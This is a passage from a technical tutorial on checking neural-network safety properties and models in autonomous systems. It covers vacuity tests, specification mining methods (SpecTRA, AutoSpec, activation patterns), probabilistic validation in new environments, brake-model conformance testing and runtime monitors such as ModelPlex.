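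To get this benefit, testers need to report conformance separately for different states. Suppose a car spends 2% of its time near the lane limit, and its perception module violates the contract in 1% of all estimates, so overall conformance is 99%. If the violations are spread evenly, 1% of the estimates near the limit are unsafe, but if they all occur near the limit, half of them are.

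## Checking a property before trusting its proof

A perception contract specifies what testers should measure. The property an engineer gives a verifier also needs checking, because a mistake in writing it can lead to a proof that is correct but useless.

One such slip is a mistake in the units. Designers often scale a network's inputs. Suppose the braking network takes the distance divided by 100 and the speed divided by 50, so that speeds of 10 to 15 m/s become 0.2 to 0.3. An engineer who forgets the scaling gives the verifier a region of 0 to 20 for the distance and 10 to 15 for the speed, which corresponds to distances of up to 2,000 m and speeds of 500 to 750 m/s. Suppose also that the network commands 0.1 plus the scaled speed, up to a maximum of 1, whatever the distance. It commands full braking throughout the stated region, so the verifier proves u ≥ 0.5, but at real speeds of 10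 to 15 m/s it commands only 0.3 to 0.4.

Swapping the lower and upper limits on an input can leave a property's input region empty. For example, no distance is both at least 20 m and at most 0 m, so a property with those limits has no counterexample and every network satisfies it. The input region may also be correct but the output condition too weak, so that a network that always brakes fully can pass.

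### Vacuity

In all these cases the property is vacuous, meaning that its proof succeeds for a reason unrelated to the property's purpose. The idea comes from model checking, which verifies hardware and software designs by exploring every state they can reach. A typical property is that every request eventually receives a grant. A design that never issues a request, perhaps because of a wiring mistake, satisfies this property. In 1997, Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM published a method for detecting such cases automatically. In their experience, about 20% of properties passed vacuously in the first verification runs on a new hardware design, and these passes always indicated a real problem.

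Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi generalised the method in 1999. In their definition, a property that holds is vacuous if some part of it can be replaced with anything and the property still holds. To check a part, it is enough to try the replacement that makes the property hardest to satisfy. For a condition on the output, that replacement is "false". For a limit on the input region, it is "true", which amounts to deleting the limit.

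We can try this test on the braking network from the first section, assuming that its formula also holds outside the region. Deleting the upper limit on distance makes the property false, because the command at 30 m and 10 m/s is 0.45. If we instead delete both speed limits, the property still holds, because the command within 20 m is at least 0.55 at every speed. The engineer wrote the property for fast approaches, but the network also brakes at more than half strength when the car is creeping towards a wall to park. The engineer should know about this behaviour, whether or not it is a fault.

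For a network that always brakes fully, every limit on the region can be removed and the property still holds, so the test raises an alarm. The test also detects an empty region, because the property still holds when "false" replaces the condition. It does not detect the mistake in the speed units. Removing the lower limit on speed makes the property about the scaled network false, so that limit appears necessary.

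### The gap between meaning and encoding

Engineers think in speeds, distances and switch positions, but a verifier works with lists of real numbers. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* calls the difference the *embedding gap* and divides the full argument for a system into three parts. Let enc be the function that turns a real situation into the network's inputs, and dec the function that turns its outputs into a command. The engineer has to prove that:

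1. the network f has the network property, Ξ(f);
2. for any network g with property Ξ, the combination of enc, g and dec has a property Φ stated in physical terms;
3. for any component h with property Φ, the whole program containing h has the property Ψ that the user wants.

A neural network verifier proves only the first statement. The unit error makes the second false. The third is false for the original braking property because half braking cannot stop a car travelling at 15 m/s within 20 m.

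Even a correct encoding may not be exact. Suppose one input records whether the car is towing a trailer, with 0 for "no" and 1 for "yes". Checking the two values as separate cases is accurate, but the computation required rises steeply as the number of categories grows. The usual shortcut is to let the input take any value from 0 to 1, even though the values in between have no meaning. This is safe because a proof for the whole interval covers both real values. However, an exact solver may return a counterexample at a value such as 0.97, and the engineer then has to work out that it could never occur.

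The VNN-LIB file format is another source of error, because it describes counterexamples and someone has to negate the property by hand. Suppose the brake command should lie between 0.5 and 0.9. A counterexample is a command below 0.5 *or* above 0.9. If the engineer writes "and" instead, no command can meet both conditions, so every network passes.

Such mistakes are hard to spot because the files are long. A one-line mathematical definition of robustness for a small image becomes a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. The paper's own illustration seems to contain a slip, giving the images 792 inputs in the VNN-LIB version but 28 × 28 pixels, or 784, in the higher-level language version.

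Vehicle is a higher-level language whose type checker compares the sizes of inputs before verification starts. The engineer writes the property in terms of the problem, along with the encoding and decoding functions, and a compiler generates the queries for the verifier. The compiler can also translate the property for Agda, a proof assistant in which engineers can prove statements about the rest of the program. CAISAR, another platform with a higher-level language, can send a single specification to far more verifiers than Vehicle can and handle several networks at once, but it does not address the embedding gap.

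Vehicle can also compile the property into a loss function, the quantity that training minimises. For the condition u ≥ 0.5, a simple loss is max(0, 0.5 − u), which is zero when the condition holds and grows as the command u falls further below 0.5. Researchers have found differences between the property optimised in training and the one the verifier checked, even for robustness. Generating both from one specification removes that source of error. If the specification is wrong, however, this may make the consequences worse, because the network is then trained towards the wrong behaviour and the verifier confirms it.

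### Reviewing a property in five steps

A review can start by tracing every part of the property to a requirement. For the braking car, the reviewer asks where 20 m, 10 to 15 m/s and 0.5 came from, and which calculation connects them to avoiding a collision. By asking about 0.5, the reviewer can find the stopping-distance problem without running any software. Tracing cannot help if the requirement is wrong, and it depends on the reviewer noticing that a number is in the wrong units.

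Next, the reviewer counts how many logged inputs fall inside the region. The count is zero for an empty region, and also for the region with the unit mistake, because no car in the log was travelling at 500 m/s. The log has to record the inputs the network receives after scaling, since readings in metres would fall inside the mistaken region. A low count is not always a fault, because a property about emergencies may cover situations that ordinary driving rarely produces. This check does not test whether the output condition is strong enough.

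The reviewer can then use a solver to find one input inside the region that meets the condition. For the original braking network, one example is 15 m and 12 m/s, with a command of 0.62. Converting the example back into physical units, or displaying it as a picture, makes an implausible value such as a speed of 600 m/s easy to notice. This check doesn't require a log, but one sensible example is little evidence about the rest of the region.

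In the fourth step, the vacuity test, the reviewer removes each limit in turn, negates the condition, and runs the verifier again. If the verifier proves a property both with the original condition and with the condition negated, either the region is empty or the tool is broken. This check would have exposed the fault in IronFleet's build tool, which reported success even for "false" after its prover crashed. An exact solver has an advantage here because a result of "unknown" does not show whether a limit matters. The test misses limits that are wrong but still affect the result, such as the ones in the wrong speed units.

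Finally, the reviewer replaces the network with deliberately bad ones and checks that the property rejects them. Software testers call a similar technique *mutation*. The table shows the results of checking five substitutes against the original property and against the rule u ≥ v²/(16d), which the previous analysis derived from the car's braking distance. That rule applies wherever the car can still stop in time.

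| Substitute network | Satisfies u ≥ 0.5 | Satisfies u ≥ v²/(16d) |
|---|---|---|
| Never brakes | No | No |
| Always brakes at half strength | Yes | No |
| Original network with its speed input fixed at 10 m/s | Yes | No |
| Brakes harder when the obstacle is further away (u = 0.5 + 0.02d) | Yes | No |
| Always brakes fully | Yes | Yes |

The original property rejects only the first substitute. The derived rule rejects four but still accepts a car that never moves, so the engineer needs another property that limits braking when the road is clear. If a substitute has property Ξ but the car crashes, then statement 2 or 3 of the three-part argument is false.

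This step finds only the faults that someone thought to build into a substitute. It can still be very effective. Fonseca and colleagues used it to expose the gap in IronFleet's specification for duplicate requests.

### Published properties that missed the data

Counting logged inputs has exposed a problem in published neural network properties. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues, 2024) examined two networks that manage internet traffic. Pensieve chooses one of six bitrates for the next 4 seconds of a streamed video. Aurora raises or lowers the rate at which a computer sends data, to avoid congestion. Established hand-written algorithms also do both jobs, and the study used logs of their behaviour as a reference.

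They measured *support*, the share of logged inputs that fall inside the region of at least one property, and *confidence*, the share of those inputs for which the logged output meets every condition that applies. The properties for these two tasks in the 2023 verification competition had a support of zero, meaning that their regions contained none of the situations in which the established algorithms had operated. An engineer could have a correct verdict on every one of those properties and still learn nothing from them about those situations.

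The researchers also tested properties that experts had written for an earlier study. For the video algorithms, support was 1% to 9%. For the congestion algorithms, support was at most 7% and confidence was between 29% and 43%, so the trusted algorithms broke the properties in most of the cases the properties covered. These low figures may be partly due to the conversion of the properties, which the experts had written about sequences of decisions and which Chaudhary and colleagues had to turn into statements about single decisions.

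### Properties from established algorithms

Chaudhary and colleagues propose generating properties from the established algorithms themselves. Their method, SpecTRA, needs only logs, not source code:

1. Divide each input's range into equal parts, which splits the input space into small boxes.
2. Keep the boxes that contain enough observations from every reference algorithm.
3. For each remaining box, collect all the outputs that any of the algorithms chose. Keep the box only if this set leaves out at least one possible output.
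4. Group nearby boxes with compatible outputs, using a clustering method that looks for dense regions.
5. Draw the smallest rectangular region around each group. The property allows any output that an algorithm chose within the group.

For video streaming, two reference algorithms yielded 30 properties in under 30 seconds. One property limits the player to the two lowest bitrates when it has only 4 to 5 seconds of video stored and the last three downloads were slow. This makes sense because a larger download might interrupt the video. On test logs, the properties had 96% support and 100% confidence for one algorithm, and 59% support and 87% confidence for the other. The second algorithm therefore broke the properties in 13% of the cases they covered, even though it had been used to define them.

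The researchers then ran α,β-CROWN on the properties, with a limit of 10 minutes each. For three versions of Pensieve, it found counterexamples to 20, 22 and 28 of the 30 properties. In the test logs, the same networks had satisfied the properties in 97% to 99% of the cases they covered. This difference is partly expected, because verification searches for rare failures. But some counterexamples may combine input values that never occur together, because the properties restrict only some of Pensieve's inputs and the verifier let the others vary independently over their observed ranges.

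Other counterexamples are easy to understand. In one, the player has a single 4-second chunk stored and the last download was slow, yet the largest version of Pensieve chooses the highest bitrate. One of the reference algorithms chooses the lowest.

SpecTRA's result for Aurora shows why generated properties also need review. SpecTRA produced a single property, which requires the sending rate to go either up or down across a wide range of conditions. Aurora's output is a real number, so an output of exactly zero, which would leave the rate unchanged and violate the property, should be rare. All three versions of the network complied in every covered case. The verifier timed out on all three, but even a proof would not have ruled out a known fault, in which Aurora kept reducing its rate to the minimum on an excellent connection. Testing the property on a network that always lowers its rate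 would have exposed this weakness, because that network would also comply.

Chaudhary and colleagues describe their properties as guidance rather than strict requirements. People use neural networks for these tasks because the networks perform better on average than the older algorithms, and a better decision may be one that no older algorithm would have made.

### Properties from labelled data

Many tasks have no established algorithm to copy. For these, *AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) generates properties from labelled examples. It trains a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the data by questions such as "is the last reading above 0.5?" so that examples with similar labels end up together. Each final group, or leaf, corresponds to a box in the input space. The property for that box requires the group's most common label or, for numerical outputs, a value within one standard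 deviation of the group's average. As a simple vacuity test on the output condition, AutoSpec discards properties that allow too wide a range of outputs, because any network could satisfy them.

On held-out data, *precision* is the share of covered examples that meet the output condition, and *recall* measures how much of the data the properties cover. The F1 score combines the two. The last column gives the share of properties that met their certified accuracy on this data.

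| Task and source of the properties | Precision | Recall | F1 | Kept to certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network throughput, human experts | 89.6% | 38.9% | 54.2% | 99.96% |
| Network throughput, plain grid | 77.6% | 99.5% | 87.2% | 99.5% |
| Network throughput, AutoSpec | 71.9% | 99.97% | 83.6% | 100% |
| Intrusion detection, AutoSpec | 99.96% | 100% | 99.98% | 100% |
| Radio beam selection, AutoSpec | 43.2% | 100% | 60.4% | 100% |

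AutoSpec did very well on intrusion detection, where each example has 78 inputs and neither the experts nor the grid could produce properties. For throughput, its properties covered far more data than the experts' did, but they were wrong in 28% of the cases they covered, compared with about 10% for the experts'. The examples are real measurements, so even a network that predicted every one of them perfectly would violate AutoSpec's properties in that 28% of cases. The F1 score weights precision and recall equally, but an engineer who has to investigate every counterexample may prefer the experts' properties.

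The recall is high mostly because the leaves of a decision tree divide up the whole input space, and those at the edges have no outer limit. In the braking example, a leaf for distances above 15 m would include distances that never appear in the data. Nearly every logged input falls inside some region, but much of a region may contain no data.

A property can also have a high certified accuracy and still be wrong whenever it applies. Jin and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to set a lower limit on each property's accuracy, but they count every example outside the property's region as correct. Suppose a data set has 50,000 examples, and a region contains 100 of them, all of which break the condition. The measured accuracy is 99.8%, and the method certifies at least 99.25% with 95% confidence. This explains how, in radio beam selection, every property could meet its certified accuracy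 while more than half of the covered examples broke the conditions. Measuring accuracy only on examples inside the region would fix the problem, but regions with little data would then get much weaker guarantees.

An engineer can still find real faults by using the properties. Jin and colleagues trained a small network to predict throughput from its last four values and checked it against AutoSpec's properties. In one counterexample, the four values rose steadily, but the network predicted a sharp drop.

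### Activation patterns

Boxes in the input space are of little use for images, so Geng and colleagues define regions by the states of the network's neurons. A *neural activation pattern* lists some neurons that must be on and others that must be off, and its region contains every input that produces those states.

Geng and colleagues illustrate this with a network of six hidden neurons and 20 points on a plane. Their method builds a pattern for a class from the neurons that are in the same state, on or off, for at least a share δ of the class's training examples. For the ten points of one class, five neurons each keep the same state, while the sixth is off for eight points and on for two. With δ = 1, the pattern contains only those five neurons and covers all ten points. Lowering δ to 0.8 adds the sixth neuron, so the pattern covers only eight.

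Lowering δ therefore adds neurons and makes the region smaller. The researchers counted how many of the 10,000 MNIST test images matched the patterns of a network with four layers of 256 neurons. These totals come from adding up their results for the ten digits:

| δ | Images that match the pattern for their own digit | Matches with the pattern for another digit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
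| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

They then used the exact verifier Marabou to look for inputs that match the patterns of two different digits. With δ = 1, they found such an input for every pair of digits, so these patterns could not serve as definitions of the digits. With δ = 0.99, they proved that no such input exists for any pair. For the digit 1, they also proved that the network answers "1" for every input that matches the pattern, however far it is from a known image. Such proofs are easier than usual because the pattern already fixes the states of many ReLUs.

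The pattern for 1 covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of that digit, or 84%. The paper's abstract gives 84% as the figure for MNIST, but the patterns cover 78% across all ten digits. Small ε-balls around the training images cover 0%. Results on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10 were weaker. No pattern existed with δ = 1, so the researchers combined patterns with ε-balls. At the largest radius, 0.12, they verified three of seven images, each against only one wrong label.

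Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, observed that many neurons in these patterns are unnecessary. Removing a neuron enlarges the region, so they look for a *minimal* pattern, from which nothing more can go without the proof failing. Their basic method, Coarsen, tries removing each neuron in turn and puts it back if the verifier can no longer prove the property. StochCoarsen removes random groups of neurons to save time. OptAdvPrune starts from images that fool the network and keeps the neurons whose states differ between those images and the pattern, which leaves only a few calls to the verifier. For the digit 0, the results were:

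| Method | Neurons in the pattern | Calls to the verifier | Test images of 0 covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original patterns | 751 | 1 | 71.5% |
| Coarsen | 480 | 751 | 98.8% |
| StochCoarsen | 532 | 33 | 93.0% |
| OptAdvPrune | 618 | 15 | 81.3% |

In this application, a stronger solver improves the property. If Marabou reached no answer within 5 minutes, the neuron stayed in the pattern, so a faster solver might have produced a larger region. The same limit rules out verifying large networks. For VGG-19, an image classifier with 8,192 neurons in the layers they studied, the researchers estimated patterns but could not verify them.

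Coverage also depends on the shape of the class. In one slice of the ACAS Xu input space, a pattern learned from the entire "weak left" area covered 26% of that area, and removing unnecessary neurons raised this to 32%.

### Judging a network by its own neurons

Using activation patterns to define a region risks circularity, because the property then concerns the answers of the same network that defined the region. In the extreme case, an engineer could define the region as all the inputs that the network labels "1" and prove that it labels them "1", which would succeed for any network, however bad.

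Mined patterns have more content than this, because the method learns each one from images that people have labelled. If a network called every 1 a 7, the pattern for 1 would still come from real images of 1, and the proof would fail. But the circularity still affects every other input in the region. If an unusual 7 puts the neurons in the same states as a typical 1, it fits the pattern for 1, and the proof certifies the wrong answer. Geng and colleagues show a test image labelled 7 that fits their pattern for 1. They argue that such images are ambiguous to people too, which is a fair defence in that case but not of the method in general.

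Combining patterns with ε-balls makes the difficulty clearer. The network was known to make mistakes within a radius of 0.05 around each of seven MNIST images. When the balls were restricted to inputs that match a pattern with δ = 0.99, Marabou proved all seven images robust at that radius, and six of them at a radius of 0.3. The network had not changed and still misclassified the same altered images, but the new property excluded them.

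This is reasonable if the pattern is used to check individual predictions. The running system can compare each input's neuron states with the pattern and treat a mismatch as a warning. With δ = 0.99, only 24 of the 7,839 matches in the MNIST test (0.3%) were with the wrong digit. In the VGG-19 experiment, the patterns rejected all the altered images that fooled the network. But a pattern is limited as a statement of what the network should do, because it refers to particular neurons and means nothing for another network. An engineer cannot test it on deliberately bad substitute networks, and has to find a new pattern every time the network changes.

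*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* calls the underlying difficulty a "chicken-egg problem". People use machine learning because they cannot write down a precise definition, but verification needs one. It argues that the specification has to be learned too, and that ε-balls are a crude way of learning one from a single example.

Properties from other sources depend less on the network. Chaudhary and colleagues point out that their properties can apply to more than one network and that people can compare them with what they know about the task. AutoSpec's properties come from labels, but Jin and colleagues used the same throughput data to train their network and to generate the properties, so a wrong label can affect both. They acknowledge that noisy or biased data can produce wrong properties, but argue that experts also learn what to expect by observing a system and can get properties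 wrong too.

Language models can also draft properties. Chaudhary and colleagues cite work from 2024 that uses them to write specifications for conventional programs, with static analysis and program verification as checks. A model that works from a program's code can repeat the circularity by describing what the code does, including its bugs. Drafting from a written requirement avoids this, but a verifier cannot check whether the draft means the same as the requirement. For the requirement "brake for obstacles within 20 m", a model might write u > 0 for every distance up to 20 m. This seems to match the requirement, but a network that always brakes at 1% of full strength satisfies it.

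## Testing whether the model holds where the system is used

A property can pass every check in the previous section and still describe conditions in which the system no longer operates. Suppose engineers record camera images on one set of roads, model the perception errors, and prove that the car is safe under that model, but the car then drives in another city, or in the same city in winter. Engineers need data from the new conditions to test whether the model still holds, because the proof about the old model stays true and running the verifier again would give the same result.

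Peper and colleagues measure this in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* using three probabilities: α is the chance that the original system lies outside the model, β is the chance that a run fails, and γ is the chance that the system in its new environment lies outside the model.

### From recorded errors to a guarantee

The method assumes that engineers know the controller and the equations of motion but can only observe the perception module from outside. They divide the possible states into small tiles and the possible perception errors into bins. In the original environment, E, they count how often the errors in each tile fall into each bin.

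A count only estimates a probability. If 10 of 100 observed errors fall in one bin, the true probability for that bin is probably near 10%, but it could be 7% or 14%. The method therefore uses a *Clopper-Pearson interval*, which contains every probability reasonably compatible with the count. At 95% confidence, this interval runs from 4.9%, the probability at which 10 or more errors would fall in the bin only 2.5% of the time, to 17.6%, the probability at which 10 or fewer would do so only 2.5% of the time. The calculation uses the exact binomial distribution, so the interval contains the true probability in at least 95% of repeated experiments, even with small samples.

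The intervals go into an *interval Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov chain moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. In the interval version, each probability can take any value in its interval. Each tile also contains many exact positions, so the same command can lead to different tiles, and an imagined adversary chooses among them. The model thus represents every system whose error probabilities lie within the intervals.

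A program called a probabilistic model checker then finds the lowest chance of success over all those systems and all the adversary's choices. This lowest chance is 1 − β. For the original environment, the guarantee is:

P( P(a run in E succeeds) ≥ 1 − β ) ≥ 1 − α

The outer probability is over the random data. If engineers repeated the whole experiment many times, their claim about the chance of success would be true in at least a fraction 1 − α of the repetitions.

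For a new environment, E′, the engineers collect new data and use Bayesian statistics. They start by treating every combination of error probabilities in a tile as equally likely, then update this distribution with the data. In the paper's example, four neighbouring bins contain 3, 7, 11 and 7 observations, and the rest are empty. Adding 1 to every bin's count gives the parameters of the updated distribution, which is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1. The engineers draw many such sets from it, and the share that falls inside the old intervals is the confidence that this tile conforms.

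If 1 − γ is the confidence that all tiles conform, the guarantee becomes:

P( P(a run in E′ succeeds) ≥ 1 − β | data from E′ ) ≥ 1 − γ

Given the new data, there is a probability of at least 1 − γ that the system's chance of success in the new environment is at least 1 − β. This guarantee no longer refers to the original environment, because β covers every system within the intervals. However, α still sets the width of the intervals. A smaller α widens them, so a new system is more likely to fit inside, but the model checker can then pick worse probabilities, which lowers the guaranteed chance of success.

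### Results for a waypoint and a mountain car

In the synthetic test, an agent must come within 2 units of a waypoint in 100 steps without touching a barrier. It knows its own position but receives noisy estimates of the waypoint's. The model has 576 tiles, with 200 estimates in each. With α = 0.05, the guaranteed chance of success was 69% from the far corner and 84% from a start near the waypoint.

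Peper and colleagues then compared unchanged and changed environments. Four data sets from the unchanged environment gave confidences of 0.65 to 0.78, while ten environments with a constant offset in the estimates all gave 0.00. This separates the two groups completely, but the offsets were large, from 2.45 to 3 units, more than the radius of the target. The success rate had already fallen to 50% at the smallest of these offsets, and it was 2.5% at the largest. The comparison leaves out offsets between 0 and 2.45, where an engineer would most need the test, because it was unclear from the success rates whether those environments belonged inside or outside the model.

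The size of the tiles had a large effect in a separate small test:

| Tile width (units) | Guaranteed chance of success | Median confidence that a tile conforms |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.6% | 0.46 |
| 0.8 | 6.7% | 0.45 |
| 0.75 | 69.5% | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 99.98% | 0.41 |

The agent is the same in every row, so the coarseness of the model causes the low guarantees in the top rows, much as a loose bound would in a verifier. The main experiment also used tiles of 0.5 units, but its guarantees were only 69% to 84%, so the two set-ups must have differed in some other way.

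The other test used the Mountain Car benchmark with noisy images. The model had 1,008 tiles with 100 observations each. Starting from position 0.2 at speed 0.07, or from position 0.3 at speed 0.06, the car had a guaranteed 99.91% chance of reaching the goal within 200 steps. The goal is at 0.45, only three or four steps away from either start, so these results reveal little about whether the car can get out of the valley, which is the hard part of the task. The validation images had the same noise level as the training images, so the test did not cover a changed environment.

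Direct testing gives a stronger result than model checking for the waypoint task. The agent succeeded in every run in the unchanged environment, which puts its success rate above 99.4% with 99% confidence, while the model checker guaranteed only 58%. The model is more useful when the system cannot yet operate safely in a new place. A person can drive the car there while its cameras record, and engineers can check the perception errors before the controller takes over.

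### What the proofs support

The appendix proof for the original environment is short and valid. The theorem assumes that, with probability at least 1 − α, every true probability lies within its interval, in which case the model checker's bound applies. The published algorithm does not ensure that this assumption holds, because it divides α among the error bins of a tile but not among the tiles. With α = 0.05 and 576 tiles, up to 29 tiles on average could contain an interval that misses the true probability.

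Dividing α among the tiles as well would fix this but would widen the intervals. In the mountain-car model, if an error bin never occurs in 100 observations of a tile, the upper limit on its probability at α = 0.05 would rise from 5.9% to 12.2%, and the model checker could assign that much more probability to the worst error. The printed algorithm also calculates intervals only for bins that occur in the data, but a sound model has to allow for errors not yet observed.

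The model must also include every tile that the system could enter next. The algorithm computes these from the corners of each tile, but a neural controller may choose a different action between the corners. Peper and colleagues found that their models covered 100% of the runs they examined, which is good evidence but not a proof. A neural network verifier could provide the proof by finding every action the controller can choose within a tile, and an exact verifier would find only those actions.

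The proof for the new environment has a different problem. It switches, without justification, from a Bayesian probability, which treats the data as fixed and the system as uncertain, to a probability over data sets, which treats the system as fixed and the data as random. The guarantee as stated above, conditional on the data, does follow if one accepts the starting assumption about the error probabilities. But engineers who use the method in many environments can expect to be right in a share 1 − γ of them only if those environments vary as that assumption describes.

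Both guarantees also assume that conditions are drawn at random again at every step. But fog can last for a whole drive, so errors in successive frames tend to be in the same direction, and a long series of similar errors can be more dangerous than the model predicts.

### Combining the confidence of many states

The theorem needs the probability that all tiles conform, but the algorithm calculates a confidence for each tile separately. Peper and colleagues describe the lowest of these as a conservative summary, but choose the median because a lack of data alone can make a tile's confidence very low.

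Neither the median nor the minimum tile confidence is a safe value for 1 − γ. If 100 independent tiles each have confidence 0.99, both the median and the minimum are 0.99, but the probability that all 100 conform is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The minimum is optimistic because it is an upper bound on the joint probability. The median can be worse. If 51 tiles have confidence 0.99 and 49 have confidence 0, the median is still 0.99, although the system certainly does not conform.

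The method updates each tile from its own counts, so the calculation treats the tiles as independent and the joint probability is the product of their confidences. For 576 tiles, a joint confidence of 95% requires about 99.991% in each. The best median confidence in the waypoint experiment was 0.78, in the unchanged environment. Even if the validation runs had visited only 100 tiles, at least 50 would have had a confidence of 0.78 or less, making the joint probability at most about 1 in 250,000. The median can be used to detect large changes, but in these experiments it provides no basis for applying the theorem.

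Requiring every tile to conform is stricter than necessary for safety, because some tiles are rarely visited or are far from any danger. Peper and colleagues suggest focusing validation on the states that matter most to the verified result. Engineers could also rebuild the model from the new data and run the model checker again. The two models took about two and five minutes to build, so rebuilding would be a practical alternative to γ for systems this small.

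### How much a clean sample can show

Suppose testers compare 3,000 independent frames with a perception contract, the state-dependent limit on estimation error, and find no violation. The true violation rate p may still be above zero. Its 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001

The bound is 0.1% per frame. A camera that records ten frames a second produces 36,000 an hour, so the data are compatible with up to 36 violations an hour. The true number may be zero, but this sample cannot show that. Five minutes of driving yields 3,000 frames, but they are not independent because successive frames share the same road and weather. To get independent evidence about fog, testers need many separate foggy drives.

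The penalties in the 2026 verification competition give a rough measure of solver error. They indicate that at most about 0.05% of α,β-CROWN's proofs were detected as false. An engineer might take this as the chance that a verdict is false, which does not grow with driving time. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of any contract violation in a single hour is at most 0.05%, testers would need about 216 million independent frames without a violation, or 250 days of recording at ten frames a second.

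The comparison depends on the tool, and for NeuralSAT the same measure gives about 5%. Reducing the doubt from sampling to that level for one hour of driving would take about 2.2 million clean frames, or two and a half days of recording. A contract violation is also less serious than it sounds, since the simulated landings described earlier averaged nearly 14 violations each and all ended safely. Still, with a reliable verifier and a few thousand test frames, sampling error leaves far more doubt than the solver does.

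### Testing a model of the brakes

In conformance testing, engineers can test a plant model by giving the same inputs to the model and the machine and comparing the results. *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014) treats this as a search for a starting condition and an input that make the two behave very differently. An engineer can use such a case to find the fault. A search that finds no such case is weaker evidence, because it may have missed the worst one.

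A plant model is conformant if its *reachable set*, all the outputs it could produce at a given time, always contains the machine's reachable set. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) points out that engineers can check this only for the tests they have run and cannot prove it in general.

Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, applied the idea to a car's front brake on a test bench. Friction varies with temperature, water and corrosion, so they added six uncertain quantities to an ordinary brake model. An optimisation program then found the tightest limits on these quantities that let the model enclose every measurement from six tests. The model also enclosed the measurements from two further tests not used to set the limits.

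For a new test, the expected probability that the model encloses all the measurements is at least

1 − k/(n + 1)

where k is the number of fitted limits and n the number of tests. With k = 6 and n = 6, this is only 14%, and the model's other parameters came from the same six tests, which weakens even that. A bound of 99% would take 599 tests. The formula also requires the new test to be *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning that the order of the tests carries no information. Every test was a single stop from 100 km/h at the same requested pressure, so the formula does not extend to gentle braking. Lützow and colleagues acknowledge that a useful guarantee would need many more tests and more varied inputs.

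They also prove that if engineers model the parts of a machine separately, and each model encloses its part's behaviour, the combined model encloses the behaviour of the whole machine. The statistical uncertainty grows, however, because k becomes the total number of limits across the parts. Their combined model of the hydraulics and the friction has 21 limits but only eight tests, so the formula gives no guarantee for it.

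The brake model was no longer accurate after a software change. When the researchers doubled one setting in the pressure controller, the pressure rose faster and left the predicted range between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds into the stop. Repeating an earlier safety proof with the old model would still have given the same result. The researchers widened two of the model's limits until it enclosed the new measurements, but they had only one test to base this on. They state that a statistical guarantee requires enough measurements made after the change. Until those are available, they recommend widening the limits by engineering judgement and repeating the safety analysis.

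Conformance testing finds such errors before anyone drives the car, so it needs no fallback. The engineers can correct the model or redesign the brakes. However, it covers only the conditions they thought to test, and they have to repeat it after every relevant change.

### Monitoring the network's neurons

Other checks run while the system operates. Cheng and colleagues built one into a proof about an Audi network that takes a camera image and outputs the next point for the car to drive to. They wanted to prove that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right.

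To express the condition on the road, the researchers trained a small second network to recognise right-hand bends from the values of neurons near the main network's output. An exact verifier then had to analyse only the last few layers. The proof also needs limits on the neuron values, but limits that hold for every possible image are so wide that they lead to counterexamples no camera would record, such as images without texture. The researchers therefore used the range of values seen in the training data, along with the range of differences between neighbouring neurons.

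With these limits they proved some properties, including the one about steering far left. They could not prove that the network never suggests driving straight on when the road bends to the right, and they suspect a weakness in the network itself. The proofs hold only while the neuron values stay within the recorded ranges, so the car has to check the values for every image and raise a warning if one falls outside its range.

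The monitor gives its warning within the same frame, before the car acts on the output. It detects unfamiliar neuron values, which may mean that the car has left its operating domain or that the training data were incomplete. It does not detect a wrong answer when the neuron values are familiar. If the second network fails to recognise a right-hand bend in such a case, the proof does not cover that image and the monitor gives no warning. For some conditions, such as traffic in the next lane, the second network did little better than chance, probably because the last layers no longer contain that information.

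False alarms can also be a problem. Suppose the monitor checks 100 neurons and 99 differences against their minimums and maximums, which gives 398 limits, all taken from 10,000 independent images. The next image from the same source has about a 1 in 10,001 chance of breaking any given limit, so up to 4% of ordinary images could trigger a warning. At ten frames a second, that could mean a warning every 2.5 seconds, which is far too often for a fallback that stops the car. Engineers can widen the limits, but then they have to prove the property over the wider ranges.

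The fallback should not rely on the same perception network. The Audi network is itself a backup for a conventional system that detects objects and lane markings. While the conventional system works, the car can ignore the network after a warning. If the network is in control because the conventional system has failed, the car needs another way to stop.

### Checking the physics with ModelPlex

Worn brakes or a wet road can't be detected from neuron values. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) addresses the plant model. It takes a model already proved safe in differential dynamic logic and derives arithmetic checks from it, along with a proof that any step that passes them preserves the safety invariant. The proofs are done in advance, so the car only has to evaluate a formula while it is running.

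*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares ModelPlex with Simplex, an older design in which a simple trusted controller takes over from a complex one, and notes that ModelPlex also checks whether the physical system complies with the model. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended the chain of proofs to the executable program and tested the resulting controller and monitors on an ordinary robot. The monitors check the remaining assumption, that the physical environment matches the model, as the robot moves.

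In one check, the braking car compares each command with the control envelope's requirement, u ≥ v²/(16d), before applying it. If the command is too weak, the car brakes fully instead. This check works for any network, verified or not.

The other check compares successive measurements with the equations of motion. In the model, a command u lowers the speed by 8u m/s every second. The check can detect a deviation only after it has affected the car, and sensor error can hide it for longer. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) shows that if each reading may be off by Δ, a check on pairs of readings can miss a drift of up to 2Δ(n + 1) over n steps. The paper therefore adds a version that tracks which true values are compatible with the whole history of readings.

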